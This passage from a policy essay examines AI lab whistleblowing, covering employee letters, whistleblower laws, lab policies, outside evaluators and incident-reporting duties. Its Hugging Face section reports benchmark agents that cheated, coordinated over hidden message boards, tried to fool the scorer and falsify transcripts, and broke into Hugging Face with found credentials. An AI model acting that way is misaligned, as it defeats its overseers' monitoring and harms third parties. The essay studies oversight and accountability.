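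The table gives the signers on a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. The shares of staff come from a slightly later count, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Company | Signers on the saved list | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 1.9% |
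| Meta | 62 | Not counted |

Most signers probably risked little. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and their companies endorsed the letter almost at once. Even so, 267 people, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. The signatures are good evidence that concern reached the top of these companies, but weak evidence of how a lab would treat staff who criticised it against its wishes. By comparison, the 2024 Right to Warn letter had only thirteen signers.

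The letter also let employees see what others thought. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. Staff at Google and OpenAI had used the same idea earlier in 2026, in a letter about military AI. They accused the US government of dividing the companies with a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

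A recent accident may have made it easier to sign. OpenAI had disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face only a week before, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signers could cite a public event without disclosing anything confidential, and at least one, an engineer at Meta, cited the attack in a comment on the list.

By 2 August, 1,324 people had signed the letter (Willison, 2026). Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, became more hopeful that the world would choose a safer course. But the letter didn't satisfy Coxon, one of the signers, who resigned in protest six weeks later.

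### What a mass letter cannot carry

More than a thousand people can share an opinion about the pace of AI development, but perhaps only four of them know that a particular test failed. The others can't vouch for the failure, and the four may be breaking a secrecy agreement if they publish it. A letter that mentioned it would lose most of its signers, and the few who remained would be easy to identify.

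Organisers also choose vague words to attract more names. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the end of humanity. Thezvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought it deliberate and right, because it let people with different fears sign. Ambiguity is reasonable in a petition, but it gives a regulator nothing to investigate. Signers' comments had the same limitation. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, for example, wrote that the relentless pace pressures labs to cut corners on safety, but didn't describe a case.

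A letter can still help the four people who know about the test if it shows them that colleagues share their concern. They may then expect testifying to damage their reputations less, which lowers the cut-off in Ercole's formula. They would still need a confidential way to report the details.

### Fewer human witnesses

Corroborating a report takes at least two people who understand what happened, and automation may be reducing the number who do. Alex Cloud, who works at Anthropic, wrote in a comment on the list that a year earlier he had written his own code, but now he gives Claude high-level instructions and it runs experiments for him. He expects this to continue, possibly until AI development involves "almost no human input". Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that models do more of the work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments.

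Cloud's and Joseph's accounts suggest that fewer people may see any given experiment closely enough to notice that something is wrong, although both were explaining why they wanted the ability to slow down and neither mentioned whistleblowing. Suppose each person who works on an experiment has a 10% chance of noticing a flaw and being willing to speak about it.

| People who work on the test | Chance that at least one speaks | Chance that at least two speak |
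|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 61% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |

Cutting the team from twenty to five roughly halves the chance of a report but lowers the chance of a corroborated one by almost 90%, so an escrow that holds a report until a second one arrives would become nearly useless.

The effect could be smaller in practice. A lab may employ more people even as fewer work on each experiment, and someone who directs many AI agents may see problems in several projects. If the agents keep complete logs, a lone witness could also cite them instead of relying on a colleague's word. But the witness needs access to those logs, and someone has to read them. A lab could keep corroboration possible by requiring at least two people from different teams to read the full results of every test for dangerous capabilities.

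## What laws and company policies protect

Laws against retaliation can lower r, the harm an employee expects from speaking, by making retaliation expensive for the lab and compensating the employee afterwards. But each law covers only certain people who report certain information to certain recipients, and an employee who finds something alarming may not know whether she qualifies.

Bullock and Arnold offer a good test case. A routine safety evaluation shows that a lab's new model can plan and carry out cyberattacks if a user makes a little effort to get around its safeguards. The attacks would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from its rivals, the lab adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to defeat, and releases the model. In Bullock and Arnold's version, the lab also misrepresents the results in public. Suppose instead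 that it publishes nothing about them and breaks no law. An employee who ran the test reports the results in confidence to a government agency, and the lab dismisses her.

| Law | Who can report | What they can report | To whom | Belief required | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | Employees in California | A violation of any law or regulation | A government agency, or someone at the company with authority to deal with it | Reasonable cause | Lost pay, damages, civil penalty, legal fees |
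| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Employees responsible for the most serious risks | A danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of SB 53 | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority to deal with it | Reasonable cause | Civil action, legal fees, temporary court orders |
| New York Labor Law section 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, lost pay, penalties |
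| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | Current and former employees, independent contractors | A violation of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Congress, a regulator, law enforcement, or someone at the company with authority to deal with it | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Most people who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act | The company, an authority and, in some cases, the public | Reasonable grounds | Set by each country, but the employer must justify the dismissal |

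### Laws that require a violation

Section 1102.5 is the most important existing protection for lab staff, according to LawAI, because most frontier developers have their headquarters in California. It lowers r for internal reports and reports to the government, but it doesn't help the tester, because the release broke no law.

More of the law on investor fraud will apply to labs as they list their shares. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. It might protect the tester if a listed lab had deceived investors about her results. But p, the chance that a report changes anything, may be low. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, notes that by March 2026 the SEC had charged only one AI-related fraud under its current chairman.

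### California's SB 53

SB 53 was the first American state law to protect AI whistleblowers specifically. It applies to reports of danger even if nobody has broken a law, but its definitions are narrow. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That probably includes the tester but not someone like Coxon, who worked on pretraining. The law doesn't protect posts on X in any case.

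A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

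The tester's case would probably meet neither condition, because the damage she foresees is well below $1 billion and a person would be directing the attacks. If her test had shown that the model could help someone build a biological weapon, SB 53 would very likely protect her. LawAI points out that the listed routes would not cover a model that gave excellent help with conventional explosives, however many people could die as a result.

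SB 53 also strengthens section 1102.5, and this may matter more. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer counts as large if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). A large lab that breaks its own framework therefore breaks state law, and section 1102.5 protects any of its employees in California who report the breach, including those SB 53 itself does not protect. If the lab's framework had promised not to release a model like this one, the tester would have a strong case. But this also gives labs a reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder to break.

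Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. Employees must use it in good faith, according to the official digest of the California Legislature's *SB 53*. The lab has to update the reporter monthly and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter. Anonymity lowers r, while the quarterly reports may raise p by informing leaders of concerns that a manager would rather suppress. Monthly updates lower e, the chance that staff mistake an honoured report for an ignored one.

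### New York and Illinois

The tester would do better in New York, whose general whistleblower law protects employees who report substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. She would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell the lab first, which would make her easy to identify. New York's RAISE Act mainly regulates what developers disclose, and it matters to staff chiefly because they can report breaches of it under the general law. Illinois also protects employees who report dangers, and requires only a good-faith belief.

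### Bills in Congress

Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792) in May 2025 with support from both parties. It was still in committee in July 2026, according to the online bill tracker PolicySoup (*AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, so these protections were not yet law.

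S.1792 would probably protect the tester. It also covers security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal a lab's model weights, and it overrides contracts in which staff give up their rights. The House version, as reproduced on Congress.wiki, bans discrimination in the conditions of "post-employment" as well as employment, which might cover a lab that stops a former employee from selling shares.

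Two later proposals would do less for staff. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal AI law, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. It wouldn't protect the tester for reporting a danger that breaks no law. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, has no section on whistleblowers in Trahan's summary. It went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

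The FRONTIER Act could weaken state protections. Section 9 of U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. It doesn't mention staff, and it exempts generally applicable laws, which should include section 1102.5. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists SB 53 among the clause's targets, so a lab might argue that the clause also overrides SB 53's staff protections. The bill would also add some protection for staff, because it would require large developers to comply with their safety frameworks under federal law, and section 1102.5 covers violations of federal law too.

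### Europe

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law. The AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act, from August 2026 under the Act's original timetable. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened a secure reporting tool in late 2025. In its first months, the tool could raise p by giving staff a competent recipient for their reports, but the Act's protection against retaliation did not yet apply.

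The Directive doesn't protect reports of dangers that break no law. But the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so releasing a model with safeguards that staff can easily defeat might be a breach. Broad duties like this bring under the Directive many of the reports that a danger standard covers in American law.

European authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, according to *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026). Like SB 53's monthly updates, these deadlines lower e. Ganz and Koch think the main deterrent to whistleblowing is the belief that nothing will happen.

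| Regime | Does it protect the tester? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5 | No | The release broke the lab's own published framework |
| SB 53 | Probably not | A much larger foreseeable harm, by one of the three listed routes |
| New York's section 740 | Probably, if she works there | A court finds the danger too speculative |
| S.1792, if enacted | Probably | The lab persuades a court that it responded appropriately |
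| June 2026 draft, if enacted | No | A federal AI law prohibited the release |
| EU Directive | Only if the release was a breach | A finding that the lab neglected a systemic risk |

### Violations or dangers

The main argument for protecting reports of danger is that the law lags behind technology. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, a music-sharing service founded in 1999. Courts took years to settle whether it and its successors were legal. Sayidali and colleagues apply the argument to the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. They consider it unclear whether an OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack and warned the government would have been protected. The attack seems to fit one of SB 53's three routes, but the employee would also have needed reason to foresee more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

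The argument against a danger standard is that almost anything an AI company does might look dangerous to somebody, and an employee with a grudge can easily describe a disagreement as a public danger. The requirement that the danger be "substantial and specific" is meant to address this. American courts have applied those words to federal employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe. The requirement would probably exclude forecasts like Coxon's, and Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that unfamiliar risks, such as AI's power to persuade, may not clearly count as dangers to public health. A danger standard therefore helps most when an employee has evidence from a particular test, which an overseer can also investigate.

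S.1792 protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, which is an unusual condition. The paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) argues that Congress should delete this condition because the employee would have to prove both the danger and the inadequate response, and the lab could cite any cosmetic measure in its defence.

The condition has a rationale in the basic model, where leaks discipline a lab best if they happen only after the lab has suppressed something. But the bill applies the same definition to internal reports. Read strictly, it might not protect an employee who tells her manager about a danger on the day she finds it, because the lab hasn't had time to respond badly. Congress could keep the condition for reports to the government and drop it for internal ones.

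### When reporting is the job

Safety researchers and red-teamers, who attack models to find their weaknesses, report risks every week as part of their work, so an employer can argue that they were doing their jobs and not blowing the whistle. Ganz and Koch want statutes to protect such reports explicitly, as Section 1102.5 already does. Without this protection, a law could leave out the people best placed to find a problem.

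Employers can reasonably worry about how this rule combines with California's SB 497. Under that law, a court presumes that a dismissal within 90 days of a protected report is retaliation unless the employer rebuts it. A researcher who sends a protected report every quarter is almost always within 90 days of the last one, so the lab would have to justify nearly any discipline.

Still, the presumption helps in cases that are hard to prove. In the earlier Bayes example, the chance that a critic's dismissal was retaliation was exactly 50%. An employee who had to show that retaliation was more likely than not would narrowly lose at those odds, but with the presumption she would win unless the lab produced evidence against it. A fair lab usually has such evidence in its records.

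These rules might not have helped Korbak, who said talking to METR was his job. Neither SB 53 nor S.1792 lists private evaluators among the recipients of protected reports. The laws could protect any reports he made to OpenAI's managers, but his messages to METR may have been unprotected even if his account is accurate.

### Contractors and outside evaluators

LawAI praised an earlier version of SB 53 for covering contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, but the enacted definition covers only employees. S.1792 covers independent contractors who work for the lab, but a researcher employed by an evaluation organisation has no contract with the lab. Gitau and colleagues write that such a researcher might, for example, see a lab report only its favourable results or mislead a regulator about them. They propose covering anyone a lab has given access to a non-public system under a written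 agreement.

Narrow definitions have excluded whistleblowers from protection before. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary of the listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later ruled that it also covers contractors' employees.

Wider coverage could reduce evaluators' access to labs. Labs often let evaluators in voluntarily, and a lab that expects them to report it may admit fewer or show them less. This risk is smaller where the law protects only confidential reports to an authority, and it would largely disappear if the law required labs to admit evaluators.

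### The press, anonymity and trade secrets

None of the American laws and bills in the table protects a disclosure to a newspaper. The EU Directive does in some circumstances, for instance if an authority failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. Even campaigners disagree about whether America should follow. Gitau and colleagues, including Ganz and Koch, propose similar exceptions for S.1792, but in their own guide, published the same month, Ganz and Koch advise against protecting public disclosure because it would be unprecedented in the United States.

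Like the fourth request in the Right to Warn letter, the proposal mainly protects leaks from labs that have failed to deal with a problem. It leaves the employee to judge whether the lab's response was adequate, often without seeing all of it. Nobody can take back a secret once it is published, but a law could reduce the damage by protecting employees who say that a danger exists and not those who reveal the technical details.

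Reporting anonymously can make retaliation harder to prove. An employee normally has to show that the lab punished her because she reported, and the lab can reply that it didn't know who had, even if managers guessed correctly and gave another reason for dismissing her. Ganz and Koch would extend protection to anyone the employer believes to be a whistleblower, which would also help a colleague wrongly suspected of reporting.

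The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law, so a whistleblower statute might stop the lab from dismissing the tester but still leave her exposed to a lawsuit over the test results she handed over. Ganz and Koch recommend immunity for every protected disclosure. LawAI suggests that if labs fear for their secrets, a law could protect only reports made to a designated office with secure systems. That seems a fair compromise if the office's staff can understand the reports.

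### What a successful claim is worth

Engineers at Anthropic earn a median of about $557,000 a year, 44–57% of it in equity, according to self-reported data that Gitau and colleagues cite. Suppose an engineer who earns that much, half of it in shares, loses two years' pay before winning her case. She has lost $557,000 in cash and shares that were worth $557,000 when the lab promised them. S.1792 would award her double back pay. If a court counted only cash as back pay, she would get $1.114 million, which equals her total loss at the original share price.

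| Growth in share price | Her loss | Share covered by double cash pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.11 million | 100% |
| Fourfold | $2.79 million | 40% |
| Tenfold | $6.13 million | 18% |

The bill also provides for other damages, which might include the shares, but American courts haven't settled how to treat unvested equity. Gitau and colleagues would add equity to the definition of back pay. With back pay doubled, the engineer could then expect to recover the full loss, given a 50% chance of winning. If back pay covered only cash and the shares rose fourfold, the engineer could expect to recover only 20%.

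Money can't repair all the harm that retaliation causes. Staff on work visas who lose their jobs may also lose the right to stay in the country, long before a court rules on their case. Gitau and colleagues propose letting them stay and work temporarily while a complaint is pending.

They also want to fine labs directly for retaliation, at up to 1% of worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $200 million, whereas a payout of $600,000 would be negligible.

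### What the labs promise

In October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Transformer describes the policy as general, with few specific protections. OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the complaint. In late 2025, Anthropic was about to publish its policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that campaigns for such policies and advises lab staff, welcomed this because no scandal or regulator had forced Anthropic to do it. Alphabet and Meta didn't reply when Transformer asked whether they would publish theirs.

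The Initiative's founder, Karl Koch, also wants labs to publish how often staff use their internal channels and what happens to the reports. OpenAI hadn't committed to this when Transformer published its article. Another company, which Koch didn't name, sent the Initiative a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign. Publishing a policy would help staff who don't know their employer has a reporting system, but it wouldn't by itself make them trust the system.

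### When a policy is more than cheap talk

A policy that promises no retaliation is cheap talk if the lab loses nothing by breaking it. Suppose instead that suppressing a report also breaks a rule that an outside body enforces, and that the lab pays a penalty F with probability m in the same period. The payoff from suppression in the basic model falls by mF, and the condition for honouring reports becomes

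h ≤ δ(b + qL + s) + (1 − δ)mF.

The last term grows as δ falls, so penalties matter most for impatient labs. In the earlier example of a race, δ was 0.76 and the right-hand side was 5.32, too low for the lab to accept a cost of 6. With the penalty added, the lab listens if 0.24 × mF is at least 0.68, so the expected penalty, mF, has to be about 2.8. With a 25% chance of detection, F has to be about 11. Even in a known final period, when δ is effectively zero and reputation is worthless, a penalty of 24 would be enough at the same chance of detection.

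A policy without a penalty can still help if the lab already meets the condition but staff are stuck in the equilibrium of mutual silence. Announcing the policy then gives them a reason to try the channel at the same time. If the lab doesn't meet the condition, the announcement only encourages staff to expose themselves to retaliation.

Published statistics make it easier to check a lab's promise to act on reports. A lab that acts on 30% of its reports would show about 12 successes in 40 reports, while one that acts on 10% would show about four. New employees could tell these labs apart without having known anyone who complained. But a lab that counts its own successes can call almost anything a success, so someone outside has to check a sample of the files.

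Whether an employee reports also depends on who will judge the report. In Ercole's model, an employee with good legal protection needed a 25% chance of success before reporting. If she thinks the legal department would uphold 15% of reports like hers and a committee of the board 35%, she will report only if she can reach the committee. Ganz and Koch accordingly want the board to govern the channel, independently of executives and lawyers. SB 53 excuses a large developer from sharing a report with any officer or director accused in it. Staff also need explicit permission to bypass their managers. A written right to contact the board would have removed the grounds for the warning that Aschenbrenner says he received over his security memo.

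## Outside evaluators and mandatory reports

Hotlines and whistleblower laws help only if an employee decides to speak. An outside evaluator who reads a lab's test logs can find a problem that no employee has mentioned, and the law can require the lab itself to report accidents.

Regular outside evaluation raises the rate of inspections that happen without a tip. In the inspection model, this makes it harder for a lab to work out who talked. Evaluators with desks inside the lab are especially effective at this, because managers can't infer anything from their arrival.

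Evaluators also give staff somebody they can lawfully talk to. An employee who answers a question takes a smaller risk than one who starts a complaint, particularly if the evaluator interviews everyone who worked on a test. Suppose nine people worked on it and one describes a flaw in private. If managers learn only that the evaluator knows about the flaw, each of the nine seems to them equally likely to be the source. The evaluator can also ask the other eight about it, so nobody has to volunteer to support a colleague. But staff need to know what they may say, especially after Korbak's dismissal. Forlini reports, however, that OpenAI itself did not link the dismissal to his contact with METR.

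### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents have to exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a "flag" that proves they succeeded. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside account of what went wrong. Tens of thousands of agents ran in parallel, and OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another. Perhaps 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July they found that they could leave each other messages in the system they installed software from. About 1,200 agents eventually used the main message board.

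Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. Submitting them would have earned full marks, but the agents wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained by cheating, so they began looking for ways to fool the scorer or falsify the transcripts. On 10 July one agent found working credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The next day it found a way to get private files from Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

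Hugging Face first announced that an AI agent system had broken in but that it didn't know which model was responsible, and OpenAI then said its own models were, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI gave more details at a security conference on 5 August. On 26 August it published a 37-page report, and the outside investigators published their own 91-page report the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

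### What OpenAI let the investigators see

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI later suspected its dismissed staff of passing information to Greenblatt. The three settled on seven questions with OpenAI about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI chose the dates and asked for one of the questions, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour.

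The investigators' planned two-day visit grew to six days over three visits. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps in this set, and OpenAI gave them a much broader one. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

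To check that the transcripts were complete, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and searched for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An evaluator can use this method without trusting the lab's description of its files, as long as the list of messages is reliable.

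The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to that model either. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, to analyze them. The model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

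The agreed questions left out the agents' use of secret message boards during training since May, their later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and whether OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and repairs were adequate. OpenAI's managers probably had the most to lose on these subjects. The company did disclose that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. But METR and Redwood did not check these statements. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

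### What the public learned

Without METR, the public would still have known about the attack but would probably have missed most of the evidence about why the agents attacked. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, notes that OpenAI's report quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning. The outside report quotes agents that recognised the attack was beyond their assigned task and joined in anyway. It also describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. It estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, all small-scale, which engineers need to know if they rely on transcripts to monitor models.

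OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. The investigators kept the right to tell readers whether a redaction mattered. They state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. This resembles the limited leak in Ebert and colleagues' model, because readers learn that something is missing but not what it is. A lab gains less from a redaction if the evaluator can announce that the missing material was important.

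### Why labs limit access

OpenAI withheld the size of the agents' budgets and some details of how it trained the research model, citing intellectual property. A competitor could use such facts, and perhaps long excerpts of raw reasoning, to improve its own models. Some records named other companies whose part in the incident was not yet public. Giving outsiders access also takes time from the people repairing the damage, and OpenAI's own investigation was still under way when the outsiders arrived. A lab may also fear that a frank report, written before the facts are settled, will be used against it in a lawsuit.

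These are better reasons for restricting what an evaluator publishes than what an evaluator sees. A lab can show a METR employee the training history under an NDA and still keep it from rivals, although each additional person with access could leak it. Intellectual property also doesn't explain why the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope, since an evaluator could publish a conclusion about them without giving technical details.

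### Altman's pledge and the White House Accord

On 12 September Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, as Korbak and colleagues recall in their letter. *The people building the most powerful AI*, a commentary by the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (Carson, 2026), reports that Amodei agreed to the same for Anthropic. Such access could remedy much of what was missing in August. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, for a full investigation, METR wants to search training data for earlier incidents, and ideally to remove parts of that data and see whether the behaviour changes. In October OpenAI was still finalising contracts with its assessors. The pledge does not stop a lab from choosing a different evaluator or ending the arrangement.

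The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the Trump administration's term for AI, followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company agreed to four layers of oversight, as Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they break into systems.
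2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for the controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have its board committee review compliance by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

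Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the terms Mascellino reports don't include publication or a report to the government, so outsiders would learn only what the company chose to tell them. Even a private audit could help staff, since directors would hear about problems from someone other than the managers responsible for them.

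### Duties to report incidents

In October, after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, the task force also told companies to report and fix rogue behaviour immediately, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Its leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification" and planned an early-warning system. But they discussed no new rules at their first official meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

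California and the EU already have binding reporting duties. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

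It isn't clear that either law would have forced OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Most of SB 53's definition of a reportable incident requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The remaining part covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents tried to falsify their transcripts, but OpenAI could have disputed that this showed such a risk. The EU's duties mainly concern models on the market, and most of the agents ran on a prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell. Hugging Face's chief executive has called for a law making labs disclose attacks by their agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Carson wants a reporting law to cover internal testing and to make labs preserve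 their logs. By OpenAI's account, a reset on 6 July had erased the messages on an earlier board.

A clear duty still has to be worth obeying. Suppose that disclosure of an incident costs a lab D, whether the lab reports it or somebody else does. If the lab hides the incident, it comes out anyway with probability d, and the lab then also pays a penalty F. Reporting is at least as good as hiding when

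D ≤ d(D + F), or D ≤ dF / (1 − d).

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The AI Act's is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with an annual turnover of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion. The table gives the largest D at which each maximum penalty is enough to get the lab to report.

| Chance that a hidden incident comes out | Penalty of $1 million | Penalty of $1.2 billion |
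|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.11 million | $133 million |
| 50% | $1 million | $1.2 billion |
| 80% | $4 million | $4.8 billion |

California's penalty therefore hardly matters to a lab that expects an embarrassing incident to stay hidden. Victims raise d for attacks like the one on Hugging Face. For an incident inside the lab's own network, d depends on staff and evaluators, so a duty to report works much better when outsiders read the lab's logs.

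### The evaluator's repeated game with the lab

Following METR's usual policy, Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models. Future access probably matters more to METR than the credits. The investigators acknowledge in a footnote that a report like theirs could discourage labs from inviting outsiders in. They say this possibility influenced their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

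A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* argues that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could remove text, refuse future access or stop the credits. OpenAI did have that power, but the investigators published the terms and their own conflict of interest, so readers can give less weight to what they chose to emphasize. Readers have less reason to doubt the counts of agents and messages, because OpenAI had little reason to want those inflated.

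Suppose access to a lab is worth a to an evaluator in each period, and publishing a damaging finding is worth w. If publication leads the lab to end access permanently with probability x, the evaluator publishes when

w ≥ x × δa / (1 − δ).

With a = 1, δ = 0.9 and x = 0.5, the evaluator publishes findings worth at least 4.5 and softens the rest. The most alarming results are still published, but readers may not hear about moderate ones. A more patient evaluator is more lenient, since at δ = 0.5 it would publish anything worth 0.5 or more. If three labs would all react this way to criticism of any one of them, the threshold at δ = 0.9 rises to 13.5.

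Ending an evaluator's access can also hurt the lab, if outsiders conclude that the lab had something to hide. This restrains the lab only if outsiders find out, so the contract should allow the evaluator to announce that its access has ended. Carson recommends a law guaranteeing access, which would reduce x to zero.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Financial auditors have long had the same conflict of interest, because the companies they examine pay them. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had also earned millions consulting for it, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave the choice of auditor to independent directors, banned auditors from selling their clients most kinds of consulting, and created a public body to inspect audit firms. The Accord has a similar board committee, but its public terms don't provide for anyone to inspect the auditors. Desai (2026)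 asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" in *Schellman CEO*, though her company sells accredited AI assurance and could gain from stricter requirements.

Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis show the risk of letting clients shop around for an evaluator. Banks that created mortgage securities paid rating agencies to rate them and could take their business elsewhere. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities that received Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Poor forecasts of house prices were also to blame. But shopping around can help a lab with weak controls get approved even if every auditor is honest. If each of three auditors independently has a 20% chance of missing the weaknesses, and the lab can learn all three auditors' views before hiring one, it has a 49% chance of finding one that will approve its controls.

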